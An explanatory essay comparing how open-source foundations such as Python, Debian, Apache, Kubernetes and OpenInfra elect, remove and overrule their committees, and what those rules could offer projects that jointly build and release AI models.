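# Community-elected boards in open-source foundations as a model for governing jointly built AI models

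## Who decides in an open-source foundation, and what a joint AI project must decide

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, copy, change and share its code. Over 90% of commercial software contains some open-source code, according to *Governance in Practice* (Oliveira, Conte and colleagues, 2026). The people who write it often work for different employers, or for none, so no common boss can settle their disputes. They still need someone to hold a bank account, own the project's name and sign contracts. An open-source foundation is a non-profit that does this for one or more projects. In many projects, the contributors elect some of the people in charge. Researchers from different institutions now build large AI models together, and they must also make decisions without a common boss.

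The Python Software Foundation, which supports the programming language Python, is a typical case. In *Things I’ve learned serving on the board of the Python Software Foundation*, Willison (2024) describes it, as a gross simplification, as a bucket of money. In 2023 it took in about $4.4 million and spent about $4.5 million, including $1.8 million on its annual US conference and $677,000 on grants. It employs 12 people, owns the Python trademarks and runs the online index from which programmers download add-on packages. It also lends its legal identity to some 20 smaller groups and handles their donations for a fee of about 10%. A separate body manages the development of Python itself. This division is common, so open-source projects are often run by more than one body.

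### Board, steering committee, conduct committee

The board of directors is legally responsible for a foundation's money, contracts and staff. The Python foundation has 12 directors, who serve three-year terms. They hire an executive director, who manages the other employees. Willison explains that it would be improper for a director to give orders to those employees directly. Much of the board's work is budgeting. In 2024, for instance, it had to work out how to ration grants because its publicity for the grants programme had brought in more applications than it could afford to fund.

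A steering committee, which some projects call a council, settles a project's technical or organisational questions. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, the project's community elects all seven members of the committee to two-year terms (Kubernetes, *Announcing the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results*, 2025). Python's core developers, the contributors with the right to change the project's code, elect a council of five.

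A conduct committee enforces the rules on how participants treat one another. Under Kubernetes' *Code of Conduct Charter*, five people receive all complaints from the community, except those arising at the parent foundation's events. They can delete a comment or eject someone from a meeting, and they keep reports confidential. The steering committee delegated this power to them. The Python foundation's board has likewise delegated enforcement to a team of volunteers.

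Of these bodies, contributors most often elect the steering committee. Their influence over the board varies a good deal. Members of the Python foundation elect its directors, but anyone can pay for a voting membership, so the voters are a wider group than the people who write Python. Kubernetes belongs to a larger body, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), where money buys more influence. Under a 2024 version of CNCF's charter, every company in the top tier of paying members appoints a director, while contributors across all the foundation's projects together elect two. Ordinary Kubernetes contributors do not vote directly for the conduct committee. The members of the steering committee elect it, and in 2022 they chose three people from eight nominees.

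The phrase "oversight board" could refer to any of these. CNCF (2019) describes its governing board as responsible for the budget and "other business oversight decisions", but calls the body that sets technical direction the Technical Oversight Committee. Outside software, the phrase often means a panel of outsiders who review an organisation's decisions but don't run it, like the one Meta set up for content moderation. A proposal for a "community-elected oversight board" is therefore hard to assess until its proposer lists the board's powers.

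Titles are unreliable in general. Oliveira and colleagues read the governance files of 54 projects and found identical titles attached to different duties, and near-identical duties under different titles. The final word on a project's direction belongs to the "maintainers" in marimo, to a steering committee in Crossplane and to a single founder in Zellij. (All three are open-source programs; what they do is irrelevant here.)

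### The founder with the final say

Projects on GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting open-source code, begin with one founding contributor, and most stay under that person's control (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025, *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*). Such a founder is traditionally called a "benevolent dictator", sometimes with "for life" added.

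The term "benevolent dictator" overstates the founder's power. Karl Fogel suggests "community-approved arbitrator" as a better description in *Benevolent Dictators*, part of Producing OSS, a handbook for people who run open-source projects. A good founder in this role joins discussions as an ordinary developer, defers to whoever knows the area best, and rules only when consensus has failed and most of the group wants somebody to decide. Zellij's written rules come close to this ideal. Its founder has the last word on large decisions and can veto the group, but is supposed to use the veto only as a last resort.

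In explaining why projects give up control by one person, Noori and colleagues stress accountability. They argue that such private control may suit a small project but becomes inappropriate once the software is infrastructure on which strangers depend. That is mostly an argument about what should happen, and the projects' histories also suggest plainer causes, such as exhaustion. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, gave up the final say in July 2018 after a bitter argument over one proposed change to the language. "I'm tired, and need a very long break," wrote van Rossum (2018) in *Transfer of power*, an email to the core developers. Van Rossum named no successor and asked whether they would now create a democracy, an anarchy, a dictatorship or a federation. Van Rossum was concerned about how they would decide on proposed changes to the language and admit new core developers, not about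 day-to-day decisions. Edge (2018), in *Python post-Guido*, reported that the burnout had been building for years.

Leadership changed in different ways at other projects. Debian, an operating system, began a transition in 1997 that led to annual elections several years later. Django, a toolkit for building websites, replaced its single leadership with a core team in 2014 and changed the structure again in 2020. At OpenDataKit, the founder died. Moving to elections does not necessarily reduce leaders' authority. O'Mahony and Ferraro's *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* describes a community whose members limited their leaders by democratic means, experimented for some years, and settled on a broader conception of authority than in their original design.

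These cases are the famous ones, so they don't establish a general pattern of development. Noori and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of governance files from 637 projects and found that the files came to define more roles and more actions over time. But the sample includes only projects that have such a file, and Oliveira and colleagues found governance files in only 72 of 8,000 popular projects. (They searched by file name, so they will have missed rules kept elsewhere.) The study by Noori and colleagues is therefore much less informative about projects that don't write their rules down.

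Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most of the world's servers, remains an exception because its founder, Linus Torvalds, normally makes the final merge into the official version, although more than 100 maintainers manage their own parts of the code. A continuity plan submitted by Williams (2026), in *Documentation*, covers what happens if Torvalds and the others who maintain the official version can no longer do the work. Within 72 hours, an organiser opens a discussion among the people invited to the latest summit of maintainers. That group then meets with the project's technical advisory board and announces next steps within two weeks. The plan does not include a vote by contributors at large.

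### Forking

Most projects have no elections, and the standard answer to what keeps their leaders in check is the fork, an independent continuation of a project from a copy of its published work. (GitHub also uses the word for the private copies that people routinely make to prepare a contribution, which have nothing to do with a split.) *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software* (Nyman and Lindman, 2013) points out that every open-source licence grants the right to fork, since the definition of open source includes permission to modify the code and distribute the result.

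In Producing OSS's *Social and Political Infrastructure*, Fogel compares a project's leader to a ruler whose subjects could copy the whole territory at any time and move to the copy. Such a ruler would govern carefully. A split, or fork, usually hurts everyone because it divides the developers and the users, so both sides have a reason to compromise before it happens. The leader has the most to lose, and controlling the official copy of the code offers little protection, since the developers can agree to treat another copy as official. Fogel concludes that actual forks are rare and that the possibility of one has most of the effect on how projects are run.

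That last claim is hard to test because a compromise that averts a fork looks much like any other compromise, but researchers can count the cases in which the threat failed and people left. The original developer of MySQL, a database program, copied it to start MariaDB out of concern about MySQL's future under its new owner, Oracle. Long-term contributors to the office suite OpenOffice left to found LibreOffice.

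Redis, a widely used database, is the best recent example. In March 2024 the company behind it replaced its permissive licence with terms that restrict some commercial uses, and former contributors responded by creating a fork named Valkey, according to RedMonk's *Valkey at Two* (2026). Eight days after the licence change, the new project had a release, hosting at the Linux Foundation and backing from several companies, according to Valkey's *2024*. Redis later conceded that the change had hurt its relationship with its community, and in 2025 it returned to an open-source licence. The fork probably contributed to that decision, and the company says the original author, who had rejoined in the meantime, did too.

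Still, a legal right to leave is of little use without the means to exercise it. Nyman and Lindman note that a fork keeps the code but loses the trademark, the reputation and, at first, most of the users. It also needs people who will maintain it for years. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to non-open licences since 2018, and found sustained forks of only five. Valkey had the support of experienced Redis contributors and large companies from the first week, but most groups of unhappy contributors have neither kind of support.

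### What goes into a joint AI model

A shared AI research artifact is a model, dataset, body of training code or test suite that several institutions build or maintain together. One of the best known is BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience workshop trained on a French public supercomputer. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects and sorts their collaboration into models, data, software, evaluation, computing power and community work. Some of this is ordinary code, but the model is not, and how it is made affects who can influence it.

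To build a language model, developers first gather an enormous amount of text and clean it, for example by removing duplicates and junk. The next stage, pre-training, is by far the most expensive. A program feeds the text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word fragment with the real one, and slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer more likely. The weights are the numbers the model learns this way. A large model has billions or even trillions of them, and together with the model's code they are enough to run it. Developers save snapshots of the model during pre-training. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions well.

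Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and often on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. They may add filters against harmful output. They then test the model and release it, usually by uploading the weights to a public site such as Hugging Face. Anyone can then download the model, adapt it to a new language or task, or shrink it to run on cheaper machines. Linåker and colleagues found that a small, selected group does the early work, and outsiders join in large numbers mostly after release. By that time the group has made many of the choices that shape the model.

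A joint project has to settle at least the following:

- Which data to train on. Copyright and privacy law bear on this, and so does the choice of languages. A change of mind after pre-training may mean paying for the training again.
- Who gets computing time. A compute provider, meaning the company or public centre that supplies the processors, offers a limited number of hours, and somebody has to divide them between small experiments and the main training run.
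- What to test the model for, and who judges whether the results are good enough.
- Whether and when to publish the model or dataset, which together with the choice of licence makes up the release decision.
- Under what licence to publish. A permissive licence allows almost any use, while "responsible AI" licences forbid certain uses. Code, data and weights may each need different legal treatment.
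- Who answers complaints. Some will concern a contributor's behaviour, as in any software project. Others will come from people outside the project, such as an author who finds a book in the training data or a person about whom the model produces something false.

These questions can be left to one company, a broad community or a body in between. Linåker and colleagues give existing examples: Meta alone controls its Llama models, a neutral foundation hosts the RWKV model, and BigScience spread its governance informally across a large network of participants.

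An elected committee is an obvious candidate to govern a joint AI project because of its record in software, but software committees developed under particular conditions. Copying code costs almost nothing, and a group that loses an argument can fork the project, leaving with a copy of everything it helped write. The project can follow a bad release with a corrected one, and it seldom needs millions of dollars' worth of computing time from a single supplier before work can begin. A large model costs far more to train, nobody can recall its weights once others have downloaded them, and companies stand to gain more from controlling it. Whether forking restrains anyone under those conditions is disputed. The question is which parts of the software design (the elections, the written decision rules, the disclosure of money, the right to leave) depend on conditions that large models lack, and which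 would work as well without them.

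## What foundation constitutions say about electing and removing a committee

A project that copies elections from open-source software also needs rules for who can vote, how to count the votes, and how to remove people between elections, so elections are harder to copy than they look. Python's rules are in *PEP 13* (2018), one of the Python Enhancement Proposals that the language's developers use to decide large changes. It is only a few pages long and has governed an election every year since 2019, which makes it a convenient main example.

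### PEP 13, clause by clause

The voters are the core developers. PEP 13 calls them the core team, since people can also join for work other than code, such as answering questions or looking after servers. A newcomer needs two-thirds of the votes in a week-long ballot of the existing team, and the council can veto the admission. Membership doesn't expire, but members who contribute nothing substantial for two years can lose active status and their vote until they start contributing again. Before the election for the 2026 council, the administrators warned 28 core developers that they were about to become inactive, according to the forum notice *Voting Eligibility for upcoming Steering Council Election (2026 Term)*. The final voter roll had 106 names.

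Each election fills five council seats. Any core developer can nominate a candidate, including themselves, and candidates need not be core developers. Nominations and the secret ballot that follows each last one or two weeks, as the outgoing council decides. The outgoing council also appoints the person who runs the election.

Members of Python's Steering Council serve until the election that follows the next feature release, in practice about a year, and can run again without limit. Three of the five members of the 2026 council were starting their sixth term, as the core developer Hugo van Kemenade noted in *Steering Council results*. Even with so little turnover, annual elections have a drawback. Eric Snow, another core developer, complained that people who submit proposals face a delay whenever a new council takes over (Python Software Foundation, 2025).

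A council member with a conflict of interest on a question must abstain. A motion passes with a strict majority of the members who don't abstain, so if two of the five abstain, two votes are enough.

The employer cap addresses a broader worry, that one company might dominate Python or appear to. At most two council members may work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates share one, the lowest-placed of the three drops out and the candidate in sixth place moves up. This repeats until the council complies. Take an invented ranking:

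| Place | Candidate | Employer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Company X | Seat |
| 2 | Ben | Company Y | Seat |
| 3 | Chloe | Company X | Seat |
| 4 | David | Self-employed | Seat |
| 5 | Emil | Company X | Disqualified |
| 6 | Farah | Company X | Disqualified |
| 7 | Gita | Company Z | Seat |

Ana, Chloe and Emil all work for Company X, so Emil loses the seat. Farah is next in line but would bring Company X back to three members, so the seat goes to Gita. The procedure needs spare candidates, and the election for the 2026 council had only six, enough to replace one winner but not two. PEP 13 has no provision for running out of candidates.

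PEP 13's limit of two Python steering council members per employer also applies between elections. If a member changes jobs, or one employer buys another, and three members end up at the same company, at least one has to resign, but PEP 13 doesn't specify who.

Before adopting this cap, core developers argued about it in a forum thread called *Flaw in PEP 8015 vote for Steering Committee*. Nathaniel Smith, who had co-written the rule, said that it didn't imply distrust of anyone. Microsoft had recently bought GitHub, and Smith asked the others to imagine the headlines if the purchase had also given Microsoft a majority on Python's council. One opponent preferred no limit, with full disclosure of employers and ample opportunity to recall people if a company abused its power. Another participant worried that colleagues from one company tend to favour the same decisions even without being told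 to.

The dispute was partly about which problem the cap should solve. Disclosure and recall can deal with open abuse but can do little about a shared way of thinking, so subtle bias is probably the better argument for a cap. Two seats in five is still a generous limit, since two members who think alike need only one more vote for a majority. The cap also applies only to seats, and PEP 13 does not limit how many of the core developers who vote can work for one company.

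If a member resigns or has been unreachable for a month, the remaining members may appoint a replacement for the rest of the term. They don't have to choose the runner-up from the last election.

Core developers can remove a council member, or the whole council, before the term ends through a vote of no confidence. One developer must call for the vote publicly, and another must second the call within a week. Voting lasts two weeks, and the motion passes if at least two-thirds of those voting support it. Removing the whole council triggers a new election immediately, while removing one member creates an ordinary vacancy that the remaining members can fill. Voters who dislike the council's majority would therefore gain little by removing its members one at a time.

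The council can expel a core developer only if at least four of its five members vote to do so. It cannot expel anyone during a no-confidence vote, which prevents it from removing critics before they vote. The council keeps its other powers during the vote. This is a small risk for a programming language, since a later council can usually undo a bad decision. But in a joint AI project, a committee facing dismissal could publish a model's weights during the two weeks of voting, and a later committee could not undo that.

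Changing PEP 13 requires two-thirds of the votes cast by core developers in a two-week ballot. The biggest change so far, in December 2024, replaced the voting method.

### The vote of December 2018

PEP 13 began as PEP 8016, one of seven proposals for replacing van Rossum's final say over Python. *PEP 8016* (Smith and Stufft, 2018) lists "be boring" as its first goal. Smith and Stufft wrote that they were not governance experts and did not think Python was a good place to try new models, so they took the details from the rules of Django, a web framework.

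*Python governance vote (December 2018)* (Durbin, 2018) reports that 62 of 94 authorised voters took part. They ranked seven proposals and "further discussion". PEP 8016 beat every other option head to head. It beat the runner-up, which would have had no central authority, by 40 to 22. The proposal closest to the old arrangement, with a single technical leader, came sixth and lost to PEP 8016 by 44 to 15.

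An option that beats each of the others head to head is called a Condorcet winner. Suppose that nine voters rank A, B and C as follows:

- four prefer A, then B, then C
- three prefer C, then B, then A
- two prefer B, then C, then A

B beats A by 5 to 4 and beats C by 6 to 3, so B is the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first choices. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, so it would eliminate B first and elect C. Python's organisers had planned to use instant-runoff voting, but they changed their minds after core developers questioned whether it reflects what voters want and Smith objected to the way a few people had imposed it, according to *Python gets a new governance model* (Edge, 2018).

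Head-to-head results can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The core developers had agreed to vote again if that happened, but the 2018 ballots produced a clear ranking of all the options. Core developer Tim Peters called this lucky in a forum thread about the result, also titled *Python governance vote (December 2018)* (2018). He recommended that the team score each option next time, because scoring is easier to understand and can't produce a circle.

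### A council of outsiders

The proposal that came last of the seven was the closest to an outside oversight board. *PEP 8013* (Dower, 2018) proposed a Council of Auditors, typically two to four people, to review controversial changes to the language. Core developers would elect the auditors but could not serve themselves. Core developers would submit proposals, and the auditors would not initiate anything. Any auditor could ask for changes for any reason, but would have to say what further work was necessary. A proposal would pass once neither the auditors nor the relevant release manager had remaining concerns.

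Removal would have been easier than under PEP 13, because a simple majority of those voting could have dismissed an auditor. A simple majority could also have reversed proposals that the council had accepted.

Lemburg (2018), a Python core developer, liked the idea of a council but objected to excluding core developers from it, because outsiders would not know why the team had made its past decisions and so could not build on them. Lemburg admired Larry Wall, the designer of the Perl language, but did not want Python to become more like Perl.

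Dower's proposal lost to PEP 8016 by 55 to 6 and beat the option of further discussion by only 32 to 29. The vote is weak evidence against outside review in general, because the voters were the people the proposal would have kept out of office, and because the proposal had other unusual features, including procedures that Dower deliberately left vague. Lemburg's objection is also strongest for questions that require knowledge of the project's history, such as how to design a programming language. Whether a model is too dangerous to publish depends at least as much on knowledge that outsiders may have and contributors may lack.

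### The election for the 2026 council

Until 2024, Python's core developers chose their council by approval voting. Each voter ticked up to five acceptable candidates, and those with the most ticks won. They now use Bloc STAR, short for "score then automatic runoff". Each voter gives every candidate between zero and five stars, and the two candidates with the most stars go into a runoff. The same ballots decide the runoff, each counting as a vote for the finalist the voter gave more stars. The winner takes the first seat, and the count repeats with the remaining candidates until all five seats are full.

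Six candidates stood for the five seats, and 74 of the 106 eligible core developers voted, as Durbin (2025) reported in *PEP 8107*. The count went like this:

| Seat | Finalists, with total stars | Runoff | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pablo Galindo Salgado (313), Savannah Ostrowski (249) | 36–19 | 19 |
| 2 | Savannah Ostrowski (249), Barry Warsaw (239) | 34–29 | 11 |
| 3 | Barry Warsaw (239), Donghee Na (191) | 38–25 | 11 |
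| 4 | Donghee Na (191), Thomas Wouters (187) | 36–33 | 5 |
| 5 | Thomas Wouters (187), Gregory P. Smith (173) | 34–26 | 14 |

The finalist with more stars won every runoff, so star totals alone would have elected the same five people. The runoff changes the result when more voters prefer the finalist with fewer stars, which can happen if a minority gives one candidate five stars and a majority slightly prefers the other. The employer cap did not affect the result.

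The core developers wanted ballots that let them express more than yes or no and left less room for tactical voting, according to STAR Voting, an organisation that promotes the method. In a poll of 51 core developers, 92% favoured the change. After the election, 87% of the 30 who answered another poll preferred the new method to the old one. The organisation has an obvious interest in reporting these results, but it also concedes that the same candidates would probably have won under almost any method.

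Voting for the 2027 council opened on 2 December 2026 and closes on 16 December (Larson 2026, *PEP 8108*). Only two of the nine candidates have served before (van Kemenade 2026, *Steering Council election*), so at least three of the five members will be new, a big change for a council with so many veterans. Nominations had fallen from 17 for the first council to six in 2025.

### Debian, Apache, Kubernetes and OpenInfra

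Under Debian's constitution (2022), developers elect a single project leader but not the technical committee, whose new members are appointed by the leader and the existing members. Members of the Apache Software Foundation, which houses many separate projects, elect its board of directors. The board leaves technical direction to the projects, according to the foundation's *Apache Corporate Governance*. The board of the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports the cloud software OpenStack, includes both directors elected by individuals and directors from paying companies, according to the foundation's *2027 Governing Board Elections*. In Kubernetes, three of the steering committee's seven seats were up for election in 2026, according to the project's *Announcing the 2026 Steering Committee Election Results* (2026). These bodies have different jobs, so the table compares how each body's members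 are chosen, not how much power it has.

| Body | Electorate | Seats | Voting method | Employer cap | Term and early removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python steering council | Active core developers | 5 | Bloc STAR | 2 of 5 | About a year; two-thirds of votes cast can remove |
| Debian project leader | Developers | 1 | Condorcet | None | One year; a simple majority of votes cast can remove |
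| Apache board | Members, admitted by vote of existing members | 9 | Single transferable vote | None, but directors disclose conflicts and abstain when necessary | One year; a majority of all voting members can remove |
| Kubernetes steering committee | Contributors | 7 | Condorcet | One-third, so 2 of 7 | Two years, with staggered elections |
| OpenInfra board | Individual members for 7 seats; paying companies fill 14 | 21 | Single transferable vote for the individuals' seats | 3 of 21 | One year for the individuals' seats |

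The single transferable vote is designed to give minorities a share of the seats. Say 100 voters are filling three seats. A candidate needs 26 votes, the smallest number that no more than three candidates can reach. Sixty voters rank A1 first, then A2, then A3, and the other forty rank B1 first, then B2. A1 wins a seat with 34 votes more than necessary. The count passes this surplus on by moving all sixty ballots to A2 at 34/60 of their value, so A2 has 34 votes and wins a seat too. B1 wins the third with forty. If too few candidates reach 26, the count eliminates the one in last place and moves those ballots to their next choices. (OpenInfra uses Meek's version, in which a computer recalculates the transfers at every stage.)

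With Bloc STAR, the same sixty voters could give five stars to each of A1, A2 and A3, no stars to anyone else, and win all three seats. Kubernetes fills several seats from the top of a Condorcet ranking, which has the same weakness. Python and Kubernetes therefore use methods that let a united majority win every seat, but they also cap the number of seats per employer. Apache uses a method that protects minorities but has no cap, while OpenInfra has both a cap and a method that protects minorities.

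If the sixty voters all worked for one company, as could easily happen in an AI project with one large partner, a cap would keep most of their colleagues off the committee. But they could still fill the remaining seats with outsiders friendly to the company, whereas a transferable vote would let the other forty voters choose who fills one seat. A project with one dominant employer would probably want both rules.

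Caps on members from the same employer do limit who can serve in practice. After the 2025 election, two of Kubernetes' seven steering committee members worked for Google, the most the rule allows, and the other five worked for five different companies, according to DaoCloud's *Paco Xu Elected to the Kubernetes Steering Committee Again*.

### Who controls the list of voters

Who can vote, and who decides that, matter as much as how votes are counted. Python's council can veto new core developers and, with four votes, expel existing ones, so it has some influence over who votes on it. Debian's constitution guards against this. The leader appoints delegates who admit and expel developers, but can't make those decisions personally or overrule a delegate's decision. The developers can overrule the delegates by a general vote. The Kubernetes charter, by contrast, lets the steering committee itself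 decide who counts as a member for elections, though the committee may later delegate this.

Kubernetes bases eligibility largely on recorded GitHub activity, which misses some kinds of work. Contributors left out can apply for an exception, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending August 30, 2026* (2026), published when six candidates were competing for the three seats. Of 1,547 eligible voters, 308 cast ballots, a turnout of about 20%, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending October 04, 2026* (2026). Turnout in Python's last council election was 70%. Four times as many people voted in the Kubernetes election, so its lower turnout doesn't make it less democratic. Python's voters are core developers who were themselves voted in by colleagues, so they are likely to care more about who leads the project.

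Python has also recently tried a wider electorate. In September 2026, members of the Python Software Foundation elected a new council for packaging, the system for distributing add-on software. Contributing, Supporting and Fellow members could vote if they had confirmed in advance that they wanted to, and core developers had no special vote (Python Software Foundation, *Inaugural Python Packaging Council Election*, 2026). The foundation held its board election at the same time, using approval voting to fill four seats from 17 candidates (Python Software Foundation, *The 2026 PSF Board Election is Open!*, 2026).

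When anyone can join an electorate, people may sign up just to swing a vote. To limit this, OpenInfra lets individuals vote in January 2027 only if they joined by 15 July 2026. A candidate also needs ten nominations. Neither rule does much to stop a company from enrolling its staff before the cut-off, which may be one reason for the employer cap.

### Removing someone, or stopping a decision

The removal thresholds in the table are hard to compare directly. If Debian, Python and Apache each had 106 eligible voters, of whom 74 took part and expressed a preference, removing a leader, council member or director would take 38 votes in Debian, 50 in Python and 54 in Apache. Apache's total is the highest because it requires a majority of all voting members, so not voting has the same effect as voting against removal. However, Apache's bylaws let members dismiss a director, or the entire board,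 "with or without cause".

OpenInfra's election rules allow a company in the top tier of membership to replace the director it appointed at any time. Directors whom individuals elect serve for a year, and the rules contain no procedure for recalling them.

Debian's developers can also stop a decision without removing anyone. Any five developers can sponsor a resolution to overrule the project leader, and if ten do, the resolution can suspend the decision immediately. (The numbers are lower if the project has fewer than a hundred developers.) Developers then vote immediately on whether the suspension lasts until the full vote. Overruling the leader takes a simple majority, overruling the technical committee takes a two-to-one majority, and changing the constitution takes a three-to-one majority.

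For an AI project, this power to suspend a decision would be more useful than a vote of no confidence. Ten sponsors could hold up a model's release before anyone had downloaded it, whereas dismissing the people who released it does nothing about the copies already in circulation. A small group could also delay harmless releases, but Debian limits this by immediately holding a vote on the suspension. The power works only if members learn about a decision before the committee carries it out, and an election rule can't guarantee that.

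### Powers that people rarely use

A constitution shows who has which formal powers, but it is a poor guide to how often people use them or what they do when the rules leave them a choice. For example, Apache's bylaws let the remaining directors fill a vacancy with anyone they like. But when the director Greg Stein resigned, the board appointed Sam Ruby based on the results of the last election, according to minutes published by the Apache Software Foundation. The bylaws also don't mention the single transferable vote, which Apache currently uses.

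In 2024, a Python core developer called for the whole council to be removed under the project's no-confidence procedure, in a forum thread titled *Calling for a Vote of No Confidence*. The council had suspended another core developer for three months without publishing the person's name or specific examples of the behaviour. The developer who started the thread argued that without examples, colleagues could not learn from the case or judge whether the penalty was fair, and some would be afraid to speak up.

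Several colleagues replied that the next election was only months away and that anyone unhappy could vote for other candidates or run themselves. One argued that publishing details would violate victims' privacy and make the conduct rules harder to enforce. Others agreed that the council had handled the matter badly but saw no bad intent that would justify dismissal. Nobody seconded the call, and its author withdrew it.

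The rules let two core developers force a vote on removing the council. In this case the developer who proposed the motion found no one to second it, but several council members answered the complaint publicly and at length. Some said that conduct cases were taking a heavy emotional toll and that the council was the wrong body to decide them. The developer withdrew the motion, expecting the Python Software Foundation to take over this work. In December 2024 the core developers amended PEP 13 to add the one-week deadline for seconding a no-confidence motion, but the document still lists enforcing the code of conduct among the council's powers.

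## What written decision rules require

Elections decide who sits on a committee, but projects make most of their decisions between elections and need a way to settle disputes over proposed changes. Oliveira and colleagues found provisions on decision-making in 53 of the 54 governance files they read. Projects differ in who has the final say. In Python, it belongs to the steering council or someone the council appoints. In Apache projects, a single committee member can block a change to the code, and in Debian, the developers can overrule the leader they elected.

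### How a proposal moves through Python

Bug fixes and small improvements to Python need no formal proposal. Major changes do, and Warsaw, Hylton and colleagues (2000), in *PEP 1*, set out the steps, which have changed since then along with Python's leadership:

1. The author floats the idea on a public forum, partly to find out whether someone has already proposed it and lost.
2. If none of the authors is a core developer, they find a sponsor, usually a core developer, who guides them through the process.
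3. The authors submit a draft. Editors check that it is complete and makes technical sense, but not whether it is likely to succeed, and give it a number.
4. The authors open a public thread. From then on, substantive arguments belong in that thread and not in private channels. The authors have to collect feedback, try to build consensus and document dissenting opinions.
5. The authors ask the steering council for a ruling.
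6. The authors or editors add a link to the ruling at the top of the proposal, which stays online whether it passed or failed.

The council doesn't have to decide every proposal itself. Any core developer with suitable experience can volunteer as the "PEP-Delegate" for a proposal, with full authority to accept or reject it. The council usually approves the volunteer, but it may refuse if, for example, the volunteer works for the same organisation as the proposal's author. Other developers can ask the council to review its choice. If the council then asks the delegate to step down, any decision the delegate has made is cancelled and the proposal becomes a draft again.

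Python's first council intended to appoint a delegate for every proposal, according to its announcement, *Initial updates to PEP 1 for Steering Council based governance*. That fits PEP 13, under which the council should use its powers as little as possible and seek consensus before it votes.

### Lazy imports, rejected in 2022 and accepted in 2025

A Python program normally starts by importing, or loading, the modules of reusable code it might need. A lazy import delays loading a module until the program first uses it. This helps most with short command-line tools, where startup is a large part of the wait. Meta had built lazy imports into its own version of Python and cut the startup time of some tools by up to 70%.

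*Lazy Imports* (Méndez Bravo and Meyer, 2022), also known as PEP 690, proposed adding the feature to the official version. The proposal would have let an application's developer switch on lazy imports for the whole program, including modules written by other people. Méndez Bravo and Meyer drafted it on 29 April 2022, opened a public discussion on 3 May, and posted a revised version in October. *The return of lazy imports for Python* (Edge, 2022) reported that two council members, speaking for themselves, criticised the revised version. One thought it had too many ways to turn the feature on and off, and Méndez Bravo and Meyer removed one of them. The other was worried about changes to the dictionary, one of Python's basic data structures.

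The Python Steering Council rejected the proposal on 2 December 2022. In its ruling, *PEP 690* (2022), the council agreed that Python should start faster but objected that the feature would split the community. Some projects would rely on modules running code as soon as a program imported them, and others would forbid it. Maintainers would need to test their code both ways, and errors could appear in unexpected places. The council also disliked parts of the implementation, but wrote that it would have rejected the proposal regardless, so improving the code would not rescue it.

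Someone in the *PEP 690* thread asked the council to list the implementation problems too, "for posterity", and a member did so from memory. Meyer asked whether the council's concerns would go away if programmers had to mark each lazy import explicitly. One person replied that a new keyword was a "no-no" because older versions of Python would treat it as an error. Petr Viktorin, the council member who had worried about dictionaries, liked explicit marking because each module's maintainers could adopt it in their own time.

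Almost three years later, on 2 October 2025, *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025) proposed roughly what Meyer had asked about. Programmers would write "lazy" before each import they wanted to delay. The proposal still had a switch to make all imports lazy, but discouraged its use. When a participant suggested marking the non-lazy imports instead, Coghlan (2025) quoted the 2022 ruling and replied that the council had already turned down any plan to make lazy imports the default. According to the *PEP 810* thread, an author then added the suggestion to the proposal's list of rejected ideas and gave the reason.

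The council accepted the new proposal on 3 November 2025, four to none. Its fifth member, Pablo Galindo Salgado, was a co-author and could not vote. In its ruling, *PEP 810*, the Python Steering Council praised the authors for improving on the rejected version and settled details they had left open, such as the choice of "lazy" over "defer". Barry Warsaw, who had sponsored the 2022 proposal and regretted its rejection, wrote the announcement.

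This is the process at its best, because the objection was specific, a different design could meet it, and one of the original authors was still interested three years later. Many rejected proposals presumably have none of these advantages, so the case shows that written reasons can help, but not how often they do.

### Apache's votes and vetoes

Apache projects try to avoid voting. Under lazy consensus, a contributor announces a plan and goes ahead if nobody objects within a set time, such as three days. In some projects, people with the right to change the code make routine changes without asking and undo them if someone complains, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache projects use consensus*. Lazy consensus does not apply to code changes in projects that require each change to be reviewed first.

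When Apache projects do vote, +1 means yes and −1 means no. Voters can use fractions to show how strongly they feel, so −0.9 means roughly that the voter hates the idea but won't stand in the way. Votes should generally stay open for at least 72 hours, so that people in every time zone can take part. Everyone in the community may vote, but only votes by members of the project's management committee are formally binding. The rest are advice. The Apache Software Foundation has different requirements for three kinds of decision:

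| Decision | What it needs to pass | Can one binding −1 stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural question | More +1 than −1 votes | No |
| Change to the code | At least three +1 votes and no −1 | Yes, with a technical justification |
| Release | At least three binding +1 votes, and more binding +1 than −1 | No |

When six committee members vote for a proposal and one votes against it, a code change fails but a release passes.

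A valid veto stands until the person who cast it withdraws it. It is valid only if the voter gives a written technical reason why the change is bad, such as a security hole or a loss of speed. Python's council, by contrast, could in principle reject a proposal with little explanation.

The voting rules do not explain why releases cannot be vetoed. A likely reason is that anyone who objects to a particular change has already had a chance to veto it, and a second veto would let one person keep everybody else's finished work from users. The community will still usually cancel the vote if someone finds a serious problem. In most cases the release manager, who prepares the release, makes the final decision.

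### Overruling the leader in Debian

Debian's developers can overrule their leader through a vote called a general resolution. They can also use it to make a decision within the leader's powers or to state the project's position on an issue. Debian's constitution sets the same procedure for all of these.

After a developer proposes a resolution on a public mailing list and finds the five sponsors, discussion lasts two to three weeks. During that time, any other developer who finds five sponsors can add an alternative to the ballot, so opponents can offer their own version instead of just campaigning for a no. The secretary then has up to a week to open the vote, which lasts two weeks. Voters rank the options, including "none of the above". The options that enough voters prefer to "none of the above" are then compared head to head.

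The leader can lengthen or shorten both the discussion and the vote by up to a week, which is awkward if the resolution is about the leader's own decision. As a safeguard, the constitution lets five sponsors, half the usual number, put a change to the timetable on hold.

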